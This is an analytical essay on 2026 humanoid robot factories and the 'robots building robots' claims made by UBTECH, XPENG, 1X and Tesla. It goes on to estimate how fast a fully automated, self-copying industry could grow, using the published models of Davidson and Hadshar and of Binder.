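UBTECH started production at a new factory in Liuzhou, in southern China, on 12 September 2026. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) reports that the factory has a planned capacity of more than 10,000 robots a year and that robots work there alongside human staff. UBTECH calls this "robots building robots". According to Global Times' *‘Robots building robots’*, which is based on the company's statement, two UBTECH models called Cruzr load and carry materials and stack and unstack pallets. Final assembly relies instead on robot arms that can share a space with people, turntables that turn the half-built robot to any side, and power-assisted lifting arms, which normally take the weight of a part while a worker guides it into place.

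Sözcü's *İnsansı robotlar kendi fabrikalarını kurdu* adds that the Cruzr robots have wheels, and that people and specialised machines still do much of the precision assembly. Each robot contains more than 2,000 screws. The humanoid screwdriving program described earlier took about three minutes a screw, so fitting them all at that pace would take about 100 hours. A person with a powered screwdriver needs a few seconds a screw. This difference probably helps explain why UBTECH's own robots work as porters. UBTECH has not disclosed what share of the work its robots do unaided, but it said in January that its Walker S2 was at most half as efficient as a human worker, according to MERICS's *UBTech*.

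The Chinese carmaker XPENG (2026) opened its line for a humanoid called IRON in the same month, and the first robot walked off it unaided. XPENG says it has automated more than 80 percent of the line's "core processes". Business Today's *A factory run by robots?* (2026) described this as robots assembling robots, but XPENG's statement doesn't mention robots doing the assembly. XPENG plans to use its first IRON robots as guides, shopping assistants and companions on patrol. It also doesn't define a core process, and people could still do most of the work on a line where most processes are automated. Suppose machines do 80 of a line's 100 steps in a minute each, and people do the other 20, such as threading cables through joints, in 15 minutes each. Then 80 percent of the steps are automated, but people do 300 of the 380 minutes of work, or 79 percent.

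1X's *NEO Factory* (2026) gives more detail. The company, which makes a home humanoid called NEO, announced in April that its factory in Hayward, California, had begun full-scale production with more than 200 employees. 1X makes motors, batteries, tendons and hands in-house, and says that machines do every step of making an actuator, starting from a spool of copper. The NEO robots only fetch parts for the human technicians and do basic warehouse work, which also gives 1X data for training them. 1X expects them to build robots eventually.

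Robots do much of the work in these factories, but humanoids do very little of it. A self-copying industry could use machines of any shape, but a purpose-built machine does only one job, and somebody has to design and install it, then adjust it whenever the product changes. General-purpose humanoids would be most useful for the jobs that nobody has found worth building a machine for.

### One robot every ten minutes

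UBTECH says that the Liuzhou line can turn out a robot every ten minutes. That is a line rate, the interval between one finished robot and the next. Each robot takes much longer to build, because many are on the line at once:

robots in progress = time to make one robot ÷ interval between finished robots

Global Times reports that every robot goes through more than four hours of testing. At a rate of one robot every ten minutes, at least 24 robots must be in testing at any moment. If assembly took 20 hours, another 120 would be in assembly.

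Amazon says that each worker's task on one of its warehouse robots takes about six minutes, a complete robot takes about an hour, and the factory makes up to 1,000 a day. A single line that released a robot every six minutes would make only 240 in 24 hours, so Amazon presumably runs several. Leju Robotics' pilot line in Shenzhen takes two hours to assemble a humanoid and can make 500 to 1,000 a year, according to China Daily's *Shenzhen launches first humanoid robot production line* (2026). That is 1,000 to 2,000 hours of assembly a year, so the line could almost reach that output by building one robot at a time.

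Ten minutes per robot is also a design target, as Sözcü points out, and UBTECH may not sustain it all year. It doesn't need to, because the planned 10,000 robots would take only 1,667 hours at that rate, or 208 eight-hour shifts. A line running non-stop would make about 52,600 a year. In the first half of 2026, before the factory opened, UBTECH sold 921 full-size humanoids, or one every 4.7 hours.

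The human labour that goes into each robot equals the time between finished robots multiplied by the number of people on shift. A line that finishes a robot every ten minutes uses 10 human hours per robot with 60 people on shift, and 100 with 600. UBTECH's statement doesn't give a headcount, so we can't calculate the labour per robot from the line rate alone.

Other factories allow a rough estimate. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that Agility plans to employ 500 people at its RoboFab factory in Oregon. Agility's target is 10,000 robots a year, but Denain and Rivière use 6,000 because they think the target is slightly overstated. They also estimate, based on battery and car plants, that factories making 10 million humanoids a year would need 40,000 to 120,000 workers. The table assumes that each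 person works 2,000 hours a year.

| Factory | Staff | Robots a year | Human hours per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBTECH, Liuzhou | Not disclosed | 10,000 (planned) | Unknown |
| 1X, Hayward | 200 | 10,000 (planned) | 40 |
| Agility, RoboFab | 500 (planned) | 6,000 to 10,000 | 100 to 167 |
| Future factories on the scale of car plants | 40,000 to 120,000 | 10 million | 8 to 24 |

All of these figures depend on factories reaching outputs they haven't reached yet. RoboFab currently makes about 150 to 500 robots a year, so its real figure is probably much higher.

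Even so, final assembly is a small part of the cost. At $26 an hour, 100 hours of assembly would add $2,600 to the cost of a robot like Digit, whose parts cost an estimated $150,000, and 500 hours would add $13,000. So most of the human work behind a humanoid probably goes into making its parts, and the machines and materials used to make them.

### Back through the suppliers

Making an actuator's motor is fairly easy to automate, because winding copper wire is repetitive. 1X had made 17,000 motors at Hayward by the end of April. If every joint in NEO's two 22-joint hands has its own motor, as the company's description suggests, those motors were enough for fewer than 390 robots. But 1X's machines start with copper and electrical steel that other companies make.

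Reducers are harder to automate. Machines cut and grind the gear teeth to within micrometres, but people set up the machines, replace worn grinding wheels and find out why a batch doesn't fit. Many of the suppliers are new to humanoids. According to an AllMind transcript, Elon Musk told investors in mid-2026 that "there is no supply chain" for Tesla's Optimus and that Tesla had to create one or make the parts itself.

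Robots are beginning to appear in this part of the chain too. Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves* reports that in September Tesla approved three companies to mass-produce Optimus components, including Joyson, a Chinese maker of car parts. AgiBot's wheeled G-series robots already load machines and do assembly work in factories through partnerships with Joyson and others, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). It isn't clear whether these robots handle any parts for Optimus. If they do, AgiBot's robots are already helping to build Tesla's, though neither company has advertised it.

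The magnets in a compact motor usually contain neodymium, a rare-earth metal. Chemical plants separate it from similar metals, and other plants turn it into powder, press it in a magnetic field, bake it and grind it to shape. People run these plants, most of which are in China. *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026) lists Chinese limits on magnet exports among the unsolved problems of Optimus. Adding robots to the assembly line in California wouldn't help Tesla get more magnets.

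Chipmaking is a stage of robot production that is highly automated but still needs a great many people. 1X buys NEO's main computer from Nvidia, which has other companies make its chips. In a modern chip plant, overhead carriers move the silicon wafers and machines print the circuits, mostly without anyone touching them. Yet TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, employs more than 80,000 people. Many of them install, repair and fine-tune the machines, using know-how that is partly unwritten. Tesla is building its own chip plant in Austin and, according to a shareholder update quoted in ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026), plans to commission the equipment in 2027.

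All these parts depend on machine tools, the lathes, mills and grinders that shape metal. Figure says some parts that took more than a week on a computer-controlled cutting machine now take under 20 seconds in a steel mould. That saves a lot of labour per part, but somebody first has to cut the mould. People still set up most machine tools and inspect the results, and they fit the sliding surfaces of the most accurate machines by hand. But Fanuc, a Japanese company that makes robot arms and controllers for machine tools, has used its own arms to help build more of them for over twenty years.

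Humanoids use very little of the world's metal. A million robots of 70 kilograms each would weigh 70,000 tonnes, whereas steelworks make nearly 2 billion tonnes of steel a year. Humanoid makers can therefore greatly increase production without a new iron mine, and their demand gives mining companies no reason to automate. Several large iron mines in Western Australia nevertheless use driverless trucks to haul ore, with controllers in a distant city, but people still service the trucks and clear blocked crushers.

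Suppose a humanoid takes 1,000 hours of human work from mining to sale, 100 of them in final assembly. A company that removed 80 percent of the assembly labour would cut the total by 8 percent. The robot would still need 920 hours of human work, including 900 outside the final assembly shown in the company's video.

### How fast people could scale up production

Denain and Rivière ask how quickly output could grow if humanoids suddenly became able to do most manual jobs. They assume that ordinary engineers, managers and workers run the factories. They mostly leave out robots building robots, because they expect this to matter only after many capable robots are at work. Their study therefore estimates how far the industry could grow before robots contributed much to making more robots. It doesn't forecast when humanoids will become that capable.

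Denain and Rivière approach the question in two ways. One is to look at growth rates, both current ones and those from past emergencies. They estimate that makers built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that production had been doubling every six months since 2022. At that pace, makers would build about 75 million in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust this trend, because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers wanted humanoids for research or marketing. Production of four-legged robots, which have real customers in inspection and security, doubled every ten months. For industrial arms, which have been sold for decades, doubling takes about eight years.

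Production can grow much faster in an emergency. American output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. Synthetic rubber went from almost nothing to a large industry, though that took four years even with government money. In the cases considered most comparable, the annual growth factor rose to between 1.4 and 2.2 times its earlier level.

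To apply this to humanoids, they imagine a surge in demand at the end of 2027. They assume that by then makers build 200,000 humanoids a year and output doubles every nine months, which is 2.5-fold growth a year. Multiplying that by 1.4 to 2.2 gives 3.5- to 5.5-fold growth a year. After three years, output would rise from 200,000 to about 9 to 33 million a year. They give the range as 10 to 30 million by the end of 2030.

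The other approach is to look for whatever would run out first. Factories take time to build. A Chinese company can build one in six to nine months if cost doesn't matter, though 10 to 12 is usual, and most Western companies need two years or more. Converting an American car plant takes six to ten months. Tesla has since done it slightly faster, at least for initial low-volume production. The last Model S and Model X cars came off their line at Fremont, California, in early May, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026), and Tesla announced on 21 October that it had started making Optimus there.

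Factory space isn't a serious obstacle. Denain and Rivière calculate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 10 square kilometres, or about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. At the density UBTECH plans for Liuzhou, it would take 14 square kilometres.

Most parts are plentiful too. The world makes 7 billion cameras and tens of billions of bearings a year. Precision reducers are the exception. A typical humanoid needs six planetary reducers, the kind in the elbow described earlier, and factories make about 3 million a year. It also needs four cycloidal reducers, which use a wobbling disc and suit heavily loaded joints, and factories make about 2 million of those a year. Either supply would limit production to 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times the 2025 output. Torque sensors and precise position sensors would run out next, at 1.25 million humanoids a year.

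Reducer supply could limit production sooner than that, because the estimate excludes other buyers. The industrial arms that help build humanoids use some of the same reducers. Dexterous hands could also triple the number of reducers each humanoid needs.

Spare parts would use up more reducers. If an actuator runs for 20,000 hours between failures, as assumed earlier, and each failure ruins a reducer, a robot that works 4,000 hours a year would need a fifth of its reducers replaced annually. A fleet of a million would then use 1.2 million planetary reducers a year as spares, or 40 percent of today's output. A fleet of 2.5 million would use all of today's output, leaving none for new robots.

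But the limit can rise. Reducers are much easier to make than chips because they don't need clean rooms, and Chinese suppliers are already expanding. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030 without a surge in demand, and think it could grow 10- to 30-fold with one.

From these constraints, they conclude that after a surge at the end of 2027, makers could clearly be building 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible, and think that more than 15 million would take unusual luck. Market forecasts that don't assume a surge are much lower. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts shipments of just over 510,000 by 2030. The higher estimates depend on humanoids becoming generally useful by 2028, so the IDC figure is a better fit for someone who doubts that they will.

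### What factories made in 2026

If humanoid numbers keep doubling every six months from 16,000, they will reach about 64,000 in 2026. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counted over 22,000 shipments in the first half of the year. By the end of September its total had passed 38,000, including more than 16,000 in the third quarter, IT之家 reports. Makers would have to ship about 26,000 in the last quarter to reach 64,000. Counterpoint expects just over 50,000 for the year, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026), which would mean a doubling time of about seven months. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) cites another research firm's forecast of around 60,000. Growth is still very fast but may be slowing a little, as Denain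 and Rivière assumed it would.

These totals depend on what counts as a humanoid. Counterpoint includes wheeled robots, and Unitree, which makes legged ones, objects to that, according to El Diario's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026). Whether small robots count matters even more. UBTECH reported selling 16,123 humanoids in the first half, but only the 921 mentioned above were full-size. Counterpoint gave UBTECH 4.4 percent of the market, or about 970 robots, so it must have left out nearly all the small ones. Including them would have raised the world total by about two-thirds.

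El Diario reports that only 13 percent of these robots went into manufacturing, compared with 34 percent into entertainment and 27 percent into research and data collection. That is about 2,800 manufacturing robots worldwide over six months. UBTECH estimated that its Walker S2 does at most half a person's work. If all 2,800 did that much, they would replace about 1,400 people in an industry that employs hundreds of millions. Only some of them work in factories that make robots or robot parts. Counterpoint's Ethan Qi told IT之家 that factory and warehouse projects are still at the proof-of-concept stage, and he expects clearer growth in the first half of 2027.

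Tesla aims to make 20,000 Optimus robots a week by the end of 2027, and Musk said that reaching this target would take at least a year. A headline in October, on TechRadar's *Unitree says its 'self-evolving robots' are the next big leap for humanoids*, described Optimus production as ramping up "to hit 20,000 robots a week", which could be mistaken for current output. In the third quarter of 2026, all the world's humanoid makers together shipped about 1,200 a week. Tesla's target comes to just over a million a year, twice the number that the world's present supply of reducers allows.

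Tesla hasn't said how many robots it has made. Its third-quarter update lists Fremont as in "initial ramp" and a larger plant in Texas as under construction, according to Infobae. Outside estimates for 2025 differ. Robotics and Automation News reports that Counterpoint gave Tesla nearly 5 percent of that year's installations, which would be up to 800 robots. Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026) puts Tesla among companies that shipped 150 to 500 each.

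The first Optimus robots from Fremont won't add much labour. Tesla is sending them to its Optimus Academy, where Musk wants 10,000 to 20,000 robots to practise tasks and generate training data. He expects work on the robot's reliability and service life to last until the end of 2027. Until then, higher production will mostly mean more robots in training.

### What to ask about robots building robots

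More factories will make this claim, and some will deserve it more than others. Three questions sort them out:

1. How many human hours go into each robot? The count should include testers, maintenance staff and anyone who operates the robots remotely. The trend matters more than the level. If a factory's hours per robot fall by half while it makes the same model at the same volume, machines really are taking over the work.
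2. What share of the parts does the site make, and who makes the rest? 1X does fairly well on this, since it makes its own motors, hands and battery packs. It still buys its computers.
3. Who repairs the line? A coil-winding machine may run all night without an operator and still need a technician in the morning. UBTECH, XPENG and 1X don't say in their announcements who fixes their equipment. A log of every stoppage over a year, with who or what cleared it, would answer the question.

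## Calculate how fast a self-copying industry could grow

Suppose robots could do every physical job behind a new robot, from mining the ore to testing the finished machine, and AI could do all the planning. Nobody would have to hire or train anyone to open another factory. The industry could turn its output into more mines, factories and robots, and its growth would compound. If g is its growth rate per year, then:

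doubling time = ln 2 ÷ g, or about 0.69 ÷ g

An industry with a g of 0.69 doubles every year. Ten doublings turn a million robots into a billion. That would take ten years at this rate, or thirty if each doubling took three years.

### Two quick estimates

Davidson and Hadshar (2025) wrote *The Industrial Explosion* for Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They call it a rough research note. It gives two estimates, both of which assume today's physical technology and plenty of capable AI to run it.

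One estimate compares the value factories add each year with what the factories cost. Value added is the value of a factory's output minus the materials and parts it buys. If a $1 billion factory adds $1 billion of value a year, all of it equipment for new factories, the equipment doubles in a year. Davidson and Hadshar write that American manufacturers added $2.6 billion of value in 2022 using $5.4 billion of buildings and equipment, so doubling would take about two years. They must mean trillions for both figures, which leaves the ratio unchanged. The Economic Report of the President's *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry, value added, in current dollars* (2025) puts manufacturing value added that year at $2,684.5 billion.

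They then adjust the two-year estimate. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, which slows growth a little. Wages make up very roughly half the cost of production, and robots would cost something too, but they think this is more than offset because robot factories could run day and night. Better management by AI might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. They settle on a doubling time of about a year or less. Simple division also overstates the doubling time, because new equipment can start making more equipment before the two years are up. With continuous reinvestment, g would be 2.68 ÷ 5.4, or about 0.5, and doubling would take 1.4 years even without the other corrections.

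The other estimate starts from a single robot. An American labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night works three times as many hours, and Davidson and Hadshar assume that AI could make it twice as productive per hour. Its work would then be worth $240,000 a year, so a robot that costs $100,000 would pay for itself in five months.

That is too fast, mainly because the price of a robot includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. An owner who expects a factory to last ten years charges each year's robots for a tenth of it. But if the number of robots has to double in a year, the industry needs a whole second factory that year, so the factory's share of the cost is ten times as high. Suppose that $20,000 of the $100,000 pays for the factory. To double in T years, a robot has to earn:

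240,000 × T = 80,000 + 20,000 × (10 ÷ T)

The two sides are equal when T is about 1.1 years.

Factories also take one to two years to build, while a five-month doubling would require new ones within weeks. Davidson and Hadshar think these problems raise the doubling time to one or two years. If AI replaced the engineers and managers whose pay may be half the cost of a robot, the doubling time would fall back to about a year or less. They trust this estimate less than the one from factories. They put the initial doubling time at around a year in their main text, but at a few years at the end of their appendix. The world's stock of robots last took six years to double.

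Neither estimate counts everything a factory depends on. Car plants need steelworks, steelworks need mines, and all of them need power stations. American manufacturers also make a lot of shampoo and breakfast cereal, which can't be used to build a new factory. A better estimate has to follow each good through the whole economy.

### An economy with two industries

John von Neumann, who designed the self-copying machine on a grid, also worked out how to calculate an economy's maximum growth rate. An example with two industries is enough to show how the calculation works.

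A hypothetical economy has 100 identical machines. In a year, each machine can either make 20 tonnes of metal or build 2.5 new machines. Each new machine takes 12 tonnes of metal and starts work at the end of the year.

With 60 machines in the metalworks and 40 in the factory, the economy makes 1,200 tonnes of metal. That is exactly enough for the 100 new machines the factory can build, so the economy doubles in a year. Every other split is slower. With 50 machines in each, the factory could build 125 machines but has metal for only 83. With 80 in the metalworks and 20 in the factory, there is more than enough metal, but the factory can build only 50 machines.

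Von Neumann's maximum growth rate is the rate at the best split, with all output reinvested. It depends on how much machinery each industry needs to make its product, and on how much of each product the others use up. For a real economy, the following has to hold for every good:

output = amount used up in making other goods + replacements for worn-out equipment + g × stock in use

A computer then finds the mix of industries that allows the highest g.

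### What the American figures give

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, applied this method to the United States. He used official input–output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from every other, and companion tables of the buildings and equipment each industry holds. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input–output tables in the 1930s. In 1945 he used them to project how much steel the country would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points.

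The tables are from 2017, and Binder keeps that year's production methods except that robots and computers replace the workers. He finds that output could double about once a year. The full calculation is in his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), which assumes a $30,000 robot that works almost non-stop and so replaces about four people. The table gives doubling times in years, calculated from the series' growth rates. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

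| Assumption added | Plants keep today's hours | Plants run day and night, with maintenance stops | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot labour is free | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computers cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Mining and fuel cost more | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| New equipment and buildings arrive late | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

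Binder expects a robot economy to fall somewhere between the last two columns. His result doesn't depend much on using American data either. With free labour and today's hours, the results for other rich countries range from 1.0 to 1.8 years, excluding Britain and Ireland, whose figures he considers unreliable.

The bottom row matters for forecasts because the familiar "about one year" describes an economy that reinvests everything, whereas Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce. They have good reason not to reinvest more, since another factory is useless without workers to staff it. Robots would remove that reason, but we can only guess how much people would then reinvest.

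The calculation also assumes the economy has already shifted towards making the means of production. Machinery is 1.1 percent of American output now, and would be 17 percent in the fastest-growing mix. In terms of the two-industry example, most of today's machines make something other than metal or machines. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long the shift would take if people's consumption never fell below today's level. With half of output available for investment and a half-year construction delay, energy production would take 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again. The number of robots would pass 20 million around the fourth year, which is broadly in line with what Denain and Rivière think factories could manage after a surge in demand. A forecast that assumes annual doubling as soon as robots are capable enough would therefore be several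 years too early.

### Why slow construction doesn't stop it

A half-built factory has used up steel and concrete but makes nothing. In an economy that doubles every year, a dollar tied up for two years could otherwise have grown to four dollars.

Even so, delays add much less than their own length to the doubling time. With plants running day and night and no delays, Binder gets a doubling time of 0.9 years. An average delay of one year for buildings raises it to 1.2 years, and two years raises it to 1.4. Materials arrive gradually during construction, so the average delay is about half the building time, and a two-year delay means a factory takes about four years to build. Most take far less. Tesla, for example, built its Shanghai factory in 168 days.

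Delays become a much tighter limit if industry gets more productive. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses a simple model with one kind of capital. If each dollar of capital makes b dollars of new capital a year, and new capital starts work after a delay of d years, then:

g = b × e^(−g × d)

With b at 0.8 and a half-year delay, g is 0.59, so the economy doubles in 1.2 years. Making every machine ten times as productive raises b to 8, but g rises only to 2.4. The doubling time falls to 3.5 months; without the delay, it would be one month. Anyone who expects doublings every few weeks therefore has to explain how robots would build a factory in much less than half a year.

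### Subtract what wears out

An industry has to replace its worn-out machines before it can grow. If each dollar of capital makes b dollars of new capital a year and lasts L years on average, then:

g = b − 1 ÷ L

Suppose b is 0.69, so that the industry would double every year if nothing ever wore out.

| Average life of capital | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Unlimited | 1 year |
| 10 years | 1.17 years |
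| 5 years | 1.4 years |
| 3 years | 1.9 years |
| 2 years | 3.6 years |
| 1.44 years | Never |

If machines last only 1.44 years, the industry spends all its output on replacing them, and if they last less than that, it shrinks. A fleet also stops growing when repairs and making spare parts take up all its working hours. Cutting machine life from ten years to five slows growth only a little, but cutting it from two years to one and a half nearly stops it.

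This looks like a problem for robots, because Agility plans on a five-year life for its Digit, and robot hands in heavy use today last one to four months. If everything in a self-copying industry wore out as fast as those hands, the industry would collapse.

Binder's figures already allow for replacing 10 to 20 percent of equipment and 2 to 4 percent of buildings each year, so subtracting wear from them would count it twice. These replacement rates are based on the age at which owners retire their machines, and machines that run all night would probably wear out sooner. Binder calculates that if wear rose in proportion to output, his growth rate with free labour and plants running day and night would fall only from 0.85 to about 0.83.

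Davidson and Hadshar's estimate from factories does need the correction, because value added is measured before subtracting wear. If a tenth of factory capital wears out each year, g falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and their doubling time rises from 1.4 to 1.7 years.

### Short-lived robots and short-lived factories

Robots would be a small part of a self-copying industry's assets. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, making robots accounts for 1.4 percent of output, compared with 19.5 percent for construction. In his figures, making robots and chips ten times as expensive raises the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.5 years with plants running day and night, and from 1.2 to 2.1 years at today's hours. That is a larger effect than he suggests when he writes that growth wouldn't change significantly. But even with $300,000 robots and ten times the computing, the economy would still double in about two years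 or less, which is extraordinarily fast.

The wear formula can separate robots from other capital. If half of output goes into new capital, robots make up about 3 percent of that capital. The industry's overall wear rate is then 3 percent of the robots' wear rate plus 97 percent of the rate for other capital. The table again uses b = 0.69.

| Robots last | Everything else lasts | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
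| 5 years | 20 years | 1.1 years |
| 6 months | 20 years | 1.2 years |
| 5 weeks | 20 years | 2.1 years |
| 5 years | 2 years | 3.4 years |

If robots lasted six months instead of five years, the doubling time would increase by about a month, but it would more than triple if everything else lasted two years instead of 20. The durability of furnaces, presses and power stations therefore matters far more to a self-copying industry than the durability of humanoids.

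The five-week row is more realistic than it looks. A $12,000 pair of hands that lasts 330 hours costs $36 per hour of work. For a robot that never stops, that is about $319,000 a year, enough to buy a complete $30,000 robot about every five weeks. Hands like that would roughly double the doubling time, while a $1,500 pair that lasted as long would add less than a month to it. Today's prices include the wages of the people who make the hands, so an automated industry could probably make them for less. Poor hands are a serious problem for companies that want to sell humanoids in the next few years, but they are a weak reason to think a robot industry could never grow quickly.

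Fast growth even makes durability less valuable. If an economy doubles every year, it grows more than a billionfold during the life of a 30-year machine, so most of the machine's work comes when it is a negligible part of the economy. Binder concludes that the industry would do better with cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. The yearly cost of owning a machine is roughly:

price × (return available elsewhere + 1 ÷ life in years)

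A $100,000 machine lasts ten years, and an $80,000 machine does the same work but lasts five. If money earns 5 percent a year, the durable machine costs $15,000 a year and the cheap one $20,000. If the money could instead be invested in an economy growing at a rate of 0.6 a year, the durable machine costs $70,000 a year and the cheap one $64,000. A self-copying industry growing that fast would therefore build the cheap machine, even though a Toyota engineer would build the durable one.

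Binder also looks at other ways to speed up production without new technology. Factories without people don't need offices or canteens, and older methods that used more labour and less machinery become attractive again when labour is cheap. American production methods from 1947 would allow more than twice the growth rate of those from 2017. He thinks these changes together could cut the doubling time to between four and eight months. He is much less sure of this estimate than of his original result, and part of it depends on how lightly a factory can be built and still work.

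### Jobs that robots can't do

The economists Jones and Tonetti argue that an economy has "weak links". If every task is essential, even an infinite supply of some tasks leaves total output limited by the rest. A robot industry that could do everything except align the mirrors in lithography machines would grow only as fast as people could align them.

Binder replies that people freed from other jobs could do the ones that remain. If people are still needed for one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold, or a little over four doublings, before it runs out of workers. He expects robots to have learned the last tasks by then.

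The reply is a good one for an economy that is already 95 percent automated, where the same workforce could make 20 times as many robots, but it is much weaker before that. A company that automates 80 percent of final assembly may remove only 8 percent of the human work behind a robot, so the same workforce could make only about 9 percent more robots. The reply also depends on freed workers being able to do the jobs that still need people, and a million former warehouse workers can't quickly replace a few thousand specialists in chipmaking.

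A related objection is that returns may diminish. Binder's method assumes that twice as many factories make twice as much. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* calls this kind of assumption a knife-edge, because if returns are even slightly lower, growth eventually slows down. That is true, but the slowdown could take a long time to matter. Suppose output rises with capital to the power of 0.95 instead of 1. After capital has grown a thousandfold, the growth rate is still 71 percent of its initial value. With a power of 0.8, it would be 25 percent. The objection therefore matters little over the first ten doublings unless returns fall off steeply.

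### Chips, copper and oil

The most specific disagreement about bottlenecks is over chips. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader argued that chip plants could be the main bottleneck because the industry is complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chip plants are a small fraction of the capital a growing economy needs, and that an industry can make up for long delays by starting more plants at once. He added that he hadn't investigated the question in detail and that a larger category in his tables might be hiding the problem. Another commenter suggested that only the most advanced chips would be hard to scale up.

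The reader has a point that Binder's method can't resolve. Input–output tables measure goods in dollars, so they can show that an economy could afford twice as many lithography machines, but not how long it would take to make them. The scarcest part still limits how many complete robots can be built, even if that part is cheap.

Raw materials are less of a worry, since iron and aluminium are abundant. Copper is harder to get, because miners have already used up the best ore, and each doubling of the economy's buildings and equipment requires about as much copper as people have mined in all of history. Binder estimates that an economy five times today's size would be mining ore with about 0.25 percent copper, half the present grade, and would need twice as much mining equipment per tonne of copper. But copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines are such a small part of the economy that even giving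 them ten times as much equipment would lower his estimate of the growth rate only from 0.79 to 0.77. Aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, though it makes motors bulkier. Humanoids have less room for bulky motors than most machines, but they need little copper.

Oil is the exception, because Binder calculates that there isn't enough left to build much more than a second copy of today's capital. Running everything on solar power with four hours of battery storage would lengthen the doubling time to 1.9 years at 2023 costs, or 1.5 years at projected 2030 costs. A commenter objected that four hours of storage isn't nearly enough for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed. Nuclear power at 2030 costs would give a doubling time of 1.4 years. Energy could therefore plausibly double the doubling time, a bigger effect than that of any metal shortage he considers.

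### Who would want all this

Another reader of Binder's series asked who would buy a car every other day. If people stay in control, the industry can grow only as fast as demand for its products. Binder answers that competition between countries would drive growth. If two equal countries could both grow at a rate of 0.8, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have more than twice the second's output after two years. He thinks that few governments would accept falling this far behind a rival, and that a country that banned robots would watch its neighbours get rich.

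This is a claim about politics, and the production tables can't support it. Countries sometimes give up advantages, and voters may prefer houses and holidays to more steelworks. But growth can be fast without being at its maximum. Binder calculates that an economy that reinvested half its output would still double every 20 months, and the goods and services going to people would double at the same rate.

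### The assumption that does most of the work

All these figures depend on robots that can do the physical work, and none of them is evidence that such robots are coming. A reader who recommended Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence of how likely it is. Binder more or less accepts this, writing that economists who forecast slow growth are in effect forecasting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right.

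Separately from the tables, he argues that an AI able to do every job a person can do remotely could also control a robot, since some of those jobs demand spatial reasoning and quick reactions. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with a two-pronged hook that has no sense of touch. If a person can do skilled work through such crude hardware, a good enough AI should be able to do it too. These examples are decent evidence about the hardware, but a remote operator can work slowly on one important job and leave the arm's upkeep to somebody else, whereas a self-copying industry has to do everything, including the upkeep.

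Robots' efficiency matters less than whether they can do the work at all. Suppose a $30,000 robot works 20 hours a day at half a person's speed, the best UBTECH's Walker S2 reached in early 2026. It would replace about 1.8 workers instead of 4.4, so robot labour would cost about 2.4 times as much as Binder assumes. That is well within his tenfold test. The calculation doesn't cover a robot that can't do the job at any speed, because the industry couldn't grow without people however little that robot cost.

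### Flies, rats and the speed limit

Growth could also speed up as robot makers gain experience. Based on how quickly costs have fallen in other industries, Davidson and Hadshar guess that the number of robots would double one to five times before the cost of making a robot halved. Halving that cost doubles the growth rate.

Suppose this takes three doublings each time. If the first three doublings take a year each, they take three years together, the next three take a year and a half, the next three nine months, and so on. The total never exceeds six years, however many doublings there are. No industry can double infinitely often in six years, so something has to set a limit, and Davidson and Hadshar look to living things for it.

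Some bacteria double in hours, but they are too simple to be a model for machines that have to rebuild an economy. Fruit flies have brains and senses, and their population can double in days in ideal conditions. Rats are a more cautious comparison and take about six weeks. Carl Shulman, who has long studied the economics of advanced AI, reasons similarly in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, which gives a doubling every few months as a possibly conservative estimate.

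Davidson and Hadshar also check whether learning could take robots that far before they ran out of energy. If robots used 5 percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth and each needed 100 watts, like a human body, there could be 100 trillion of them. That is a billion times the number of humanoids that had been built when they wrote, or about 30 doublings. If the cost of robots halved with every three doublings, the doubling time would fall from a year to a few hours. If each halving took five doublings, it would fall to a few days, and if each took only one, to less than a second. The last result is absurd, so we can't conclude much from such a long extrapolation. They also warn that factories and other equipment may not get cheaper as quickly as robots.

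The fly proves that no law of physics prevents a complicated machine with a brain from copying itself within days, but not that a machine made of steel and copper could do the same. A fly grows at room temperature, without smelting any metal, from molecules that its cells assemble in enormous numbers at once. It also gets ready-made sugars, amino acids and vitamins from the yeast and fruit it eats, so by the standard for self-copying factories, it imports many of its most difficult parts.

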